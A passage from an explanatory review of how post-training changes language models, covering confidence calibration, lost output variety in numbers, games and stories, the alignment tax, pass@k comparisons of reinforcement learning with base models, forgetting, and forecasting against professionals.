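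But both methods had an AUROC of about 0.76, so the probe was no better at separating right forecasts from wrong ones. In this model, it mainly corrected the scale of the confidence estimates. The results were more striking for two general-purpose models that hadn't been trained for this forecasting task. For GLM-4.5-Air, the probe reduced ECE from 0.255 to 0.102 and raised AUROC from 0.69 to 0.78. For GLM-4.7-Flash, it reduced ECE from 0.287 to 0.054, but the gain in AUROC was no longer clear after the researchers removed cases in which the reasoning had already revealed the answer.

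The probes had an advantage because they were trained on forecasts with known outcomes, nearly 12,000 for the GLM models. Using known outcomes to rescale the stated probabilities might have brought much of the same benefit. Sarfati and colleagues tried this in a separate mathematics experiment, on a model trained to state calibrated confidence, and the rescaled figures had an ECE of 0.125, slightly better than the probe's 0.143. They also had no true base model for comparison. Base models' stated confidence is unreliable too, so tuning may not have created the gap between these models' internal and stated confidence.

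*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests why the gap exists. It found one direction in a model's internal activity that tracks how likely an answer is to be right, and another that controls the model's stated confidence. The two were almost perpendicular, so a change along one had little effect on the other. Steering the stated confidence to match the internal estimate greatly reduced calibration error. Directions found in base models also worked in their tuned versions, which suggests tuning kept much of the base model's mechanism for stating confidence.

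### Can users just ask?

Users of a closed model often can't see its probabilities or internal activity, but they can ask how sure it is. Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that asking often worked better than using the model's probabilities. They tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2 on trivia, science questions and common misconceptions. GPT-4's ECE on trivia was 0.078 when they estimated its probabilities and 0.024 when they asked it for a percentage.

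On science questions, the gain depended on the prompt. GPT-4's ECE was 0.219 with the estimated probabilities and 0.201 with a single stated percentage, but only 0.056 when it had to list four possible answers with a probability for each. People also become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. The results were weaker for Llama 2 and Claude 1. On trivia, for instance, Llama 2's stated percentages were better calibrated but worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

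More recent evidence suggests that a model's answer probabilities are better calibrated than its stated confidence. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, tested base and tuned versions of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three sets of multiple-choice questions. In the nine tests of tuned models, the probabilities were better calibrated eight times and tied once. Tuning narrowed the gap in eight of the nine cases, partly by making the probabilities less well calibrated. Their ECE rose in all nine cases, while the ECE of stated confidence fell in six and rose in three.

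The two studies disagree partly because they compared stated confidence with different measures. The companies behind the closed models often didn't reveal token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that agreed. If all ten agree, this estimate is 100%, and no temperature adjustment can lower it. For Claude, the default sampling settings also excluded less likely tokens, which would have made the answers agree more often. Proskurina and colleagues read the probabilities of the listed options directly.

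The two studies also used different models and questions. Tian and colleagues mostly tested the leading commercial models of 2023 on questions with free-form answers, while the later study used small open models. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that even when the answers are identical, the choice of measurement can change which signal looks better.

Question difficulty also matters, because some models' stated confidence is nearly the same whatever the question. The table shows this for two of the tuned models in Proskurina and colleagues' study.

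| Tuned model and test | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | ECE, stated | ECE, answer probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, easy science | 82.2% | 90.4% | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, common sense | 75.9% | 91.1% | 0.159 | 0.115 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 68.4% | 91.8% | 0.237 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B, easy science | 83.4% | 93.8% | 0.119 | 0.102 |
| Mistral 7B, common sense | 69.2% | 92.2% | 0.276 | 0.152 |
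| Mistral 7B, MMLU | 59.7% | 91.5% | 0.354 | 0.223 |

Llama's stated confidence was slightly higher on MMLU than on the easy science questions, although it got far more of the MMLU questions wrong. So a low ECE for stated confidence on one easy test is weak evidence that the model can tell when it is likely to be wrong.

Tuning also does not always make models overconfident. On the easy science questions, the base and tuned versions of Llama were equally accurate, but tuning raised the average stated confidence from 49.2% to 90.4%, which greatly improved calibration. The tuned version of Qwen 2.5 7B was still very underconfident on the common-sense questions. It answered 82.5% of them correctly but stated an average confidence of 39%.

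## How much variety do tuned models lose, and is it worth having?

A model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer will give that answer almost every time. This does no harm if the question has one right answer and the model gives it. But if many answers would do, as with a story or a random number, its output becomes repetitive, and sometimes predictable enough for an opponent to exploit.

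### Random numbers and hiding places

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) tested two sizes of Llama 3.1, each as a base model and after four kinds of tuning. One was Meta's Instruct recipe. The other three came from Tülu 3: supervised tuning, DPO, and the full recipe, which adds reinforcement learning.

They first asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 answers. The tuned models strongly favoured 7, which is also a popular choice among people, and the Instruct model gave 7 most of the time. The base models' most common answer was also 7, but by a much smaller margin. On a standard measure, the tuned models' answers were roughly ten times as far from an even spread as the base models' answers, or more. The supervised version was the closest to even of the four tuned models.

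Here tuning seems to have exaggerated an existing preference, as typicality bias predicts, whereas text-davinci-002's preference for 97 was unrelated to davinci's for 42. West and Potts raised the temperature until each small tuned model had at least as much next-token entropy as the base model, but its numbers were still less evenly distributed. The extra randomness mostly produced outputs that weren't valid numbers.

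They then asked for ten random numbers at once. Three of the four large tuned models now spread their choices across the numbers more evenly than the base model, but they did so by avoiding repeats. Ten random draws from eleven numbers contain 3.2 repeats on average, and only about one sequence in 650 has none. The tuned models' sequences most often had no repeats, while the base models' most often had three, the same as a real random generator's. People also avoid repeats when they try to write down random numbers.

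Two games show what predictability can cost. In rock paper scissors and hide-and-seek, the models played against a program that could see their probabilities and always countered the most likely move. If a hider's favourite spot has probability q, the program searches there and wins with probability q, so the hider's wins minus losses per 100 rounds come to

100 × (1 − 2q)

With seven hiding places, a perfectly random hider would score 71.4. The table gives the net scores of the 70-billion-parameter models.

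| Player | Rock paper scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random | 0.0 | 71.4 |
| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tülu 3, supervised tuning | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu 3, with DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu 3, full recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

The program found the base model in about a quarter of the rounds and the Instruct model in 69%. Supervised tuning accounted for more than half of Tülu 3's drop in hide-and-seek performance, and most of the rest came with DPO. The 8-billion-parameter base model also did better than all its tuned versions at both games. In rock paper scissors, the tuned models became even more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, as people also do.

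These results come from one family of base models, and the prompts were worded slightly differently for the base and tuned versions. Few real opponents can see a model's probabilities, though one who plays often enough could estimate them. West and Potts acknowledge that a model that can run code doesn't need to make up random numbers itself. The weakness matters more where a program can't make the choice, such as in creative writing.

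### Original poems and pleasant ones

West and Potts also compared poems from three 70-billion-parameter models: the base model, Llama-Instruct and the full Tülu 3. Each model wrote five four-line poems on each of four topics (coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones). People recruited online saw two poems on the same topic and said which was more original, which was more pleasant or which they preferred. Each question had its own set of comparisons, so that a judgement about one wouldn't influence another. There were 60 comparisons for each question on each topic, or 720 in all. A statistical model then turned the comparisons into a ranking.

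| Model | Wins for originality | Wins for pleasantness | Wins for preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama-Instruct | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tülu 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The coffee poem that won for originality described caffeine dancing through the writer's receptors. One of the tuned models, by contrast, used only two opening lines across its five coffee poems, one about a rich aroma and the other about a steaming cup.

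If the three models had been equally likely to win each originality contest, the base model would have won all four about once in 81 tries. But each poem appeared in only eight comparisons on average, so the individual rankings are rough. Counting only winners also favors a model whose poems vary more in quality, because it is more likely to produce both the best poem and the worst. West and Potts chose this method because people usually judge art by its best examples.

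The readers' preferences correlated modestly with pleasantness (0.34) and essentially not at all with originality (−0.08). If the people who rate answers for AI developers have similar tastes, preference tuning will reward pleasant poems whether or not they are original. Readers recognised the originality of the base model's poems but ranked them below the middle for preference, at a median of 10.5 out of 15.

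### Elias and the lighthouse

The repetition is clear in a larger sample. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, gave four models five versions of the request "Write a story", running each version 1,000 times per model. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a small Olmo reasoning model. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of the same 11 words. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% and "keeper" in 48.1%, and the names Elias, Mara and Elara each appeared in 13% to 27%. The other six words were occupations, such as clockmaker and librarian. Claude gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

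Hamilton and Mimno report little difference between the four models. That is true of lighthouses, which were common in stories from all four, but not of the characters' names. Elias appeared mostly in Gemini's stories, Mara in GPT's and Elara in Olmo's, while Claude rarely used any of the three.

The researchers then looked for the source of the words and ruled out published and amateur fiction. The name Elias was about 900 times as frequent in the models' stories as in a collection of 2,700 recent novels, and only 235 of 272,600 stories that people had posted to a Reddit writing forum mentioned a lighthouse. The words were also rare in the web text used to pretrain Olmo 3.

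The 11 words were more common in Olmo 3's post-training data, especially in the later stages. At least one of them appeared in 3.0% of the stories used for supervised tuning, 8.0% of the preferred stories used for DPO and 10.9% of those used for reinforcement learning. This suggests that preference data contributes to the pattern, but a model that matched even the highest of these proportions would write such a story only about one time in nine. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that frequency can't explain the pattern. They speculate that tuning teaches models to avoid the copyrighted characters and adult content in many of the other stories and fall back on the safest kind of story, but they haven't tested this.

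The formula for ideal RLHF shows how a rare kind of story could become the most common. If a model writes a lighthouse story for 3% of requests, raising that to 88% means multiplying the odds by about 240. This takes a reward advantage of only 5.5β, where β is the penalty weight, or 0.55 points of reward when β is 0.1.

A simpler possibility is that the models' stories resemble those in the training data that answer equally bare requests. Most stories in that data, and on Reddit, answer detailed requests, whereas these models were told only to write a story. The study didn't separately examine the stories that answer bare requests. It also didn't test base models, so the case that tuning produced the lighthouse stories rests on how rare the words are in the pretraining data.

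*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) made a better comparison with people, using prompts and human-written stories from the same Reddit forum. Human judges and three automatic methods all found that stories by ten models resembled one another more than people's stories did. The most advanced models in particular converged on a generic plot, so that a single story could pass for a person's but a set of them lacked the variety of stories by many authors.

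### Do different companies' models give the same answers?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argued in *Artificial Hivemind* that switching between models doesn't work well as a way to get variety. They collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real users and found that models repeated themselves and also gave answers similar to each other's. In the best-known example, as described by the technology news site The Decoder, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the results fell into two groups: time as a river and time as a weaver.

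*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) checked this against answers from 43 models that the original team had shared. The river appeared in 90.2% of the metaphors and weaving in 3.3%, alongside many other rare comparisons. In one way, then, the answers were even less varied than the original result suggested. But time was an unusually favourable example for the original claim, since it was one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried with newer models.

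Their more important objection is that answers can count as similar while expressing different ideas. Jiang and colleagues measured similarity by comparing embeddings, on a scale where identical texts score 1, and treated scores above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. Answers to different prompts score about 0.11, but that is a poor baseline for judging 0.8, because any two answers to the same prompt share a topic and much of their vocabulary. When Schaeffer and colleagues paired answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the median score was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8.

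In the original study, 61.2% of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas, so the models do converge, but much less than the first comparison implied.

A fair test would also need answers from people, because they too have compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online but left them out because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

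Very short answers avoid the problem of measuring similarity. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, gave 105 models 96 requests such as "Name a tree" and counted only exact matches. Asked to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. They had thousands of words to choose from, so this is strong evidence of agreement between models from more than twenty developers. It doesn't show how much of the agreement comes from tuning, because base models learn from much the same web text and may agree too.

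### Same meaning, different form

Embeddings also miss much of what makes two answers different to a reader. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, had people rate 90 pairs of answers for similarity in meaning and in form. Similarity between whole-answer embeddings correlated with the ratings for meaning at 0.417, compared with 0.606 for a method that matched the answers sentence by sentence. The whole-answer embeddings' correlation with the ratings for form was 0.140, too low to distinguish from chance.

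They then compared 18 models on 279 prompts, using 25 measures of content, wording, layout and style. For each measure they calculated

N = (D_random − D_between) / (D_random − D_within)

where D_within is the average distance between two answers from the same model to the same prompt, D_between is the distance between answers from different models, and D_random is the distance between answers picked at random from all prompts and models. If N is 1, switching models changes the answer no more than asking the same model again. If N is 0, two models' answers to one prompt differ as much as random pairs do.

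| Measure | Within one model | Between models | Random pairs | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning, by embedding | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.91 |
| Shared phrases (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.34 |
| Use of headings | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.24 |
| Type of opening | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.12 |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that models say similar things in different words. The evidence that models differ in layout and openings is strong, since answers from two models differed about five times as much as two answers from one model. The evidence that they differ more in wording than in meaning is weaker. The random pairs mostly answer different prompts, the same undemanding baseline that Schaeffer and colleagues criticised, and this raises N for any measure that responds to topic. In raw distance, switching models increased the difference in meaning by 74% and the difference in shared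 phrases by only 12%, though the phrase measure can't exceed 1, which limits how much it can rise. It isn't clear whether N or raw distance is the right scale to use.

Qiu and colleagues compared 15 models from 2024 to 2026 and found that individual models had become more repetitive. Of the 22 within-model measures of variety that clearly changed, 17 fell. Differences between models increased on 14 of the 21 measures that changed. The distance between models fell by 10.0% when measured with embeddings, but rose by 9.6% when measured by sentence-by-sentence matching. Model sizes and designs also changed over the period, so tuning may not have caused either trend.

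In a separate comparison, preference tuning made the answers of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 more alike in content. The distance in meaning between their answers fell from 0.252 after supervised tuning to 0.172 after DPO and then 0.164 after RLVR, and their wording converged as well. But the Allen Institute for AI built both models and reused some of Tülu 3's data in Olmo 3, so models from rival companies might not converge as much.

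### Counting letters instead of answers

One of the largest reported losses of variety is in *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026). Liu sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a set about common misconceptions, and grouped similar answers. The base version of Qwen 3 14B averaged 9.26 groups per question, and the tuned version averaged 3.58. All ten answers fell into a single group for 1.0% of questions with the base model and 28.5% with the tuned one.

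The main method groups answers by their letters rather than their meaning, although Liu calls the groups semantic clusters. It lists the pairs of neighbouring letters in each answer, including spaces, and groups two answers together if at least 40% of the pairs found in either answer occur in both. The method therefore groups "It is safe to eat" with "It is not safe to eat", which share 16 of 19 pairs (84%), but separates "Paris" from "The capital is Paris", which share 4 of 18 (22%).

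Answer length also matters a great deal, because the large gap in the average number of groups exists mainly for very short answers. Liu had limited answers to 40 tokens. On 50 of the questions, raising the limit to 200 increased the tuned model's average from 3.02 groups to 8.30. Liu accepts that part of this increase is mechanical, and stresses that 8% of the questions still produced a single group, compared with almost none for the base model.

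The gap also depends on the model:

| Base model and tuned version | Base | After supervised tuning | Fully tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 9.26 | not available | 3.58 |
| Mistral 7B, tuned as Zephyr | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned as Tülu 3 | 9.46 | 9.02 | 9.31 |

By this count, the full Tülu 3 recipe barely reduced the variety of Llama 3.1 8B's output. But in West and Potts' hide-and-seek game, the same recipe lowered the net score of a model of that size from 33.8 to −55.2. Ten explanations of a misconception can make the same point in mostly different letters, but a model can't vary a hiding place by rewording it. Neither number measures the variety of a model's output in general.

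When Liu grouped the answers by embedding instead of by letter pairs, the share of the 790 questions to which the tuned Qwen model gave a single answer rose from 40% to 79%. Giving a single answer is often no loss. For example, when asked what happens to someone who eats watermelon seeds, the tuned model said all ten times that the seeds pass harmlessly through the body, and a wider range of answers to that question would have to include some false ones.

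Uniform answers make errors harder to detect. In tests on long scientific answers, agreement between repeated attempts was the best available sign that an answer was right. But if all ten attempts agree on every question in a set, agreement can't separate the right answers from the wrong ones. Liu found that the entropy of the model's token probabilities still helped a little on such questions, but its AUROC of 0.603 was not much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

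### How much of the base model's variety is error?

A base model can also look varied because it makes many different mistakes. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave open-ended requests from real users to Llama 3 8B and its Instruct version. They sampled ten answers to each request from each model and counted how many differed in meaning. The base model averaged 8.13 distinct answers and the tuned model 2.58. A reward model gave the base model's answers an average quality score of 1.28 and the tuned model's 7.62.

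The second ratio means little, because the zero point of a reward score is arbitrary. Adding ten points to every score would leave the order of the answers unchanged but cut the ratio to 1.56. Reward models are also trained on the same kind of preferences that developers use for tuning, so their scores may be biased towards tuned models' style. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that many of the base model's answers were bad. If a base model responds to a request for a holiday destination with a hotel advertisement or a list of further questions, each counts as another distinct answer.

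The obvious remedy is to count only valid answers, and a small example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Suppose people ask two models for a good place to spend a summer holiday. The base model names a place only 40% of the time, but then chooses evenly among 20 good ones. Its other outputs are irrelevant and all different. The tuned model always names a good place but chooses evenly among only six. Each of the base model's places has a 2% chance of coming up on any attempt, so after K attempts the expected numbers of different places are

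base: 20 × (1 − 0.98ᴷ)

tuned: 6 × (1 − (5/6)ᴷ)

| Expected number of | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Different outputs in 10 attempts | 9.7 | 5.0 |
| Different valid answers in 10 attempts | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| Different valid answers in 100 attempts | 17.3 | 6.0 |

The base model's answers are more varied if every answer counts, but the tuned model's are more varied if only valid ones do. Even then, the base model overtakes it at the 17th attempt, because the tuned model has run out of new places to name. How useful this is depends on how easily people can discard the bad outputs. A computer can check a thousand programs overnight, but few readers would go through a hundred stories to find the good ones.

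Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, applied this idea to Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and their tuned versions. They took 108 programming competition problems and removed the goal from each, leaving only a description of the input, so a model could write any program that accepted that input. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned something for every test input. Two programs counted as the same if they always returned the same results. For creative writing, they used 100 story prompts and had GPT-4.1-mini judge quality and similarity.

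On measures that ignored quality, tuned models were, as usual, less varied than base models (Cohen's d of −1.53 for programs and −3.60 for stories). When the measure also required quality, tuned models were more varied (d of 1.34 for programs and 1.50 for stories). Models with preference tuning also did better than those with supervised tuning alone.

Among working programs, preference-tuned models still produced more duplicates than supervised ones, but they wrote so many more working programs that they had more distinct ones overall. The comparison used 32 attempts per problem and, as in the holiday example, more attempts might favour the more varied model.

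The scoring is also flawed. Shypula and colleagues compared programs in pairs, and their formula, as printed, counts a working program and a broken one as different. A model that wrote 16 copies of one working program and 16 broken programs would score 0.52 out of 1 for variety. The formula for stories doesn't have this problem, but it uses a tuned model as the judge, which may be biased toward other tuned models' writing.

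There is good evidence that base models produce useful variety as well as errors. In the spectrum tuning experiments, base models overtook instruction-tuned ones in the number of different valid answers when the prompt included three examples. West and Potts discarded invalid answers from every model before counting, so errors can't explain the variety in base models' random numbers either.

### Several answers in one

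Tuned models may also combine information that a base model would spread over several answers into one longer answer. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024), Lake, Choi and Durrett argue that this and the removal of irrelevant content explain much of the apparent loss of variety.

Suppose a war had five main causes. Each time someone asks about them, a base model names just one, which varies, while a tuned model always lists all five. Over many attempts, the base model gives five different answers and the tuned model gives one. The tuned model would therefore score as less varied on every measure in this section that compares whole answers, even though someone who asks only once learns five causes from it and one from the base model.

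In Schaeffer and colleagues' metaphor data, most of the variety was inside answers that listed several metaphors instead of giving one. Of 750 answers from 15 recent models, 132 were lists, and five of the models wrote most of them. The researchers measured variety as the number of equally common metaphors that would have the same entropy as the answers. This number was 6.23 for all the answers but only 1.86 for those that gave a single metaphor. The study had no base models to compare, so it doesn't show that tuning moved the variety into lists.

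The argument works best for questions that ask for information. A list of five causes is usually a better answer than one cause picked at random, and a model that gives everyone the same list has lost nothing of value. The argument is weaker for stories, because one story can't contain all the others the model might have written, and for games like hide-and-seek, where a player has to pick one spot. Lists can also be narrow. If a million people ask for holiday ideas and all get the same five places, each person has a choice, but the model never suggests anywhere else.

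## Do tuned models do worse on tests and on forecasts of real events?

Some loss of variety or calibration might be acceptable if tuned models did better at the tasks people give them, but in 2022 it wasn't clear that they did. OpenAI's researchers reported in their InstructGPT paper that RLHF had lowered GPT-3's scores on several public tests. They called this an "alignment tax", meaning ability that a developer gives up to make a model behave as wanted.

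Scores fell on SQuAD and DROP, which ask questions about a passage, on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a scene, and on translation from French to English. OpenAI recovered some of the loss by mixing pretraining text back into the training, which changed the objective to

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + γ · average log probability of pretraining text

where γ sets the weight of the extra term. The resulting model beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still trailed it on the other tests. Raising the KL penalty instead cost a lot of reward and never fully restored the SQuAD and DROP scores. A likely reason is that the penalty only covers answers to the prompts used in tuning, so it does little to protect abilities that those prompts don't call on.

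A year later, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* found almost no difference in average exam scores before and after RLHF. On the multiple-choice parts of a large set of exams, the base model averaged 73.7% and the tuned model averaged 74.0%, though scores rose on some exams and fell on others. OpenAI didn't compare the two models on written answers because the base model's weakness at following instructions would have made the comparison unfair. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 chose the right option about as often after post-training as before, even though its confidence in those options had become much less reliable.

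### Ability gained after pretraining

Developers now use post-training to teach reasoning as well as good behaviour, and this has a large effect on test scores. The best evidence comes from the pretraining losses of successive models, which OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 while debating how to slow AI development down. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compares these losses with a capability score that combines many tests. He points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives the numbers.

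| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 were equally good at predicting text after pretraining, yet o3 scored 22 points higher. For scale, GPT-6.2 Astra, released more than a year later, scored 27 points above o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Some of it comes from the extra computing o3 uses to reason at length before answering each question, but o3 learned to use that time well through training.

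Pretraining mattered too. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored ten points higher without being a reasoning model. OpenAI's chief scientist argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that other methods are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same curve. He argues that, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

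The figures in the table fit both sides of this disagreement equally well. Pretraining may have given GPT-4o and o3 the same latent ability, with reinforcement learning only bringing out more of it in o3, or reinforcement learning may have created the ability. Either way, a developer who stopped at the base model would have a much less useful product.

There are also doubts about the measurements. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) explains that OpenAI measured loss on a fixed set of held-out data from its own codebase. Two models with equal losses might therefore still differ on history or law. Anthropic used different data, so a Claude loss can't be compared with a GPT loss. Anthropic also ran its own models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's models in their public one. Mowshowitz mentions that changes in how OpenAI's models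 split text into tokens may be a problem, and that the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the curve is an artefact.

The balance between the two stages may have changed since. Cotra and Denain, who work at the evaluation organisation METR, calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Pretraining was improving slowly during the earlier speed-up in capabilities. The research group Epoch AI found that the best capability scores began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and the leading developers turned to reinforcement learning.

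All the capability scores come from tuned models. They show that models with similar pretraining can have very different abilities after different post-training. Without scores for the base models, we can't tell whether tuning made them worse at anything.

### One attempt or many

A comparison with base models depends heavily on how many attempts each model gets. Researchers use a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then

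pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and the score for a test is the average over its problems. Suppose a test has ten problems. A base model has a 10% chance of solving each one on any attempt. A tuned model has a 90% chance on six of them and no chance on the other four.

| Attempts per problem | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 54% |
| 8 | 57% | 60% |
| 9 | 61% | 60% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 60% |

The tuned model is far better for someone who wants one answer, but the base model is better if they can generate a hundred answers and check them automatically.

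Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, they compared models trained by RLVR with the models they started from, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models won at one attempt, but their lead shrank as k grew, and with tens or hundreds of attempts the starting models usually overtook them. On one set of programming problems, RLVR raised the success rate at one attempt from 23.8% to 28.1%. With 128 attempts, the starting model solved about half of the problems and the trained model 42.8%. (The starting models in the programming tests had already been through instruction tuning, though those in most of the mathematics tests had not.)

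They also found that the base models already gave the trained models' solutions fairly high probability. They concluded that RLVR makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already find, but that the model stops finding some others. This fits the theory, since the RLVR objective penalises lost variety only slightly.

One objection is that a model can reach a right answer by bad reasoning. In the American mathematics competition AIME, a common test for these models, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses per problem would include the right answer for 64% of the problems. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted an attempt as successful only if another model also judged its reasoning correct. By this measure, the RLVR model stayed ahead of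 its base model on AIME problems up to 1,024 attempts.

The objection is a good one for AIME, but it doesn't refute the original finding. Yue and colleagues read base models' solutions to some of the hardest problems and found valid reasoning for most of those problems. The base models also overtook the trained ones on programming, where a program that passes a set of tests is very unlikely to be a lucky guess.

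Longer and broader training might give a different result. In *ProRL* (2025), NVIDIA researchers used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. On some tasks, the trained model regularly succeeded where the starting model had failed on every attempt. The range of problems it could solve grew most where the starting model had been weakest, and grew little or not at all in areas of mathematics the starting model already handled well. This starting model was a reasoning model too, so *ProRL* shows that reinforcement learning can extend a tuned model's range, but it is only indirect evidence that it can extend a base model's.

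In theory, RLVR can make a very rare solution common. Suppose a base model finds the right solution once in a million attempts, a right answer gets a reward of 1, and the penalty weight β is 0.05. Tuning to the optimum would multiply the model's odds of success by e²⁰, or about 485 million, so it would almost always succeed. But training can only reinforce solutions the model produces, and the chance of it producing this one even once in 16 attempts is about 1 in 60,000. Training on easier problems could help by making each step of the harder solution more likely, which may be why *ProRL*'s long and varied training worked on problems where shorter runs had failed.

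Tuned models clearly do better on the first attempt, which is the one that matters most for most users. Whether reinforcement learning also widens the range of problems a model can solve has become harder to settle as models have improved. Tuned models now solve open problems in mathematics. To show that reinforcement learning had added nothing to their range, someone would have to find the same proofs by sampling from a base model, which could take an impractical number of attempts.

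### Which kind of tuning forgets more?

Reinforcement learning seems to damage old abilities less than supervised tuning does, although the InstructGPT researchers blamed RLHF for the alignment tax. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small Qwen 2.5 model on new tasks in mathematics, science and using software tools. They used supervised tuning in some runs and reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards in others, then tested the model on unrelated abilities such as programming and general knowledge. When the two methods produced equal performance on the new task, the model trained by reinforcement learning had lost less of its other abilities.

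Their explanation is that forgetting depends on how far training moves the model's answers on the new task, measured by KL distance. For example, a model might give answers A, B and C with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, where A and B are right and C is wrong. The nearest model that is always right gives A and B with probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375, at a distance of log(1/0.8), or 0.22. Reinforcement learning tends towards a nearby solution like this one, because it reinforces answers that the model already gives. In supervised tuning, the target comes from whoever wrote the demonstrations. If they always wrote B, the model has to move a distance of log(1/0.3), or 1.20, even though it ends up right no more often than the nearest model.

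The researchers checked this with a small network that had to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. It could answer with any odd digit for an odd image and any even digit for an even one. When they chose correct demonstrations as close as possible to the network's existing answers, supervised tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. So staying close to the starting model protects old abilities, and reinforcement learning is one way to do that. This may also be why Xie and colleagues' model learned more from its own GSM8K solutions than from the supplied ones.

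*RL's Razor* is consistent with the InstructGPT result because it compares two ways of teaching the same task, whereas OpenAI compared a model after RLHF with one that had been taught no new task. A reward model can also keep rewarding changes of style long after the answers are good enough, while a right-or-wrong reward stops changing a model once its answers are always right. The Qwen model had also already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment measured the loss of a tuned model's abilities.

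### Forecasting against professionals

Forecasts of real events test a model's picture of the world more directly than exams or mathematics problems, whose answers someone already knows. The outcome of a forecast event can't have been in the training data, and a proper scoring rule can grade the model's probabilities.

Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested the best models of mid-2025 on 464 questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. The models' Brier scores appeared to be better than those of the site's general crowd but were significantly worse than those of a group of expert forecasters.

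Metaculus has since run its own series of contests between AI systems, or bots, and professional forecasters. Typical questions in spring 2026 were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by a given date. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports the scores of a team of the best bots against a team of professionals. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals won.

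| Season | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

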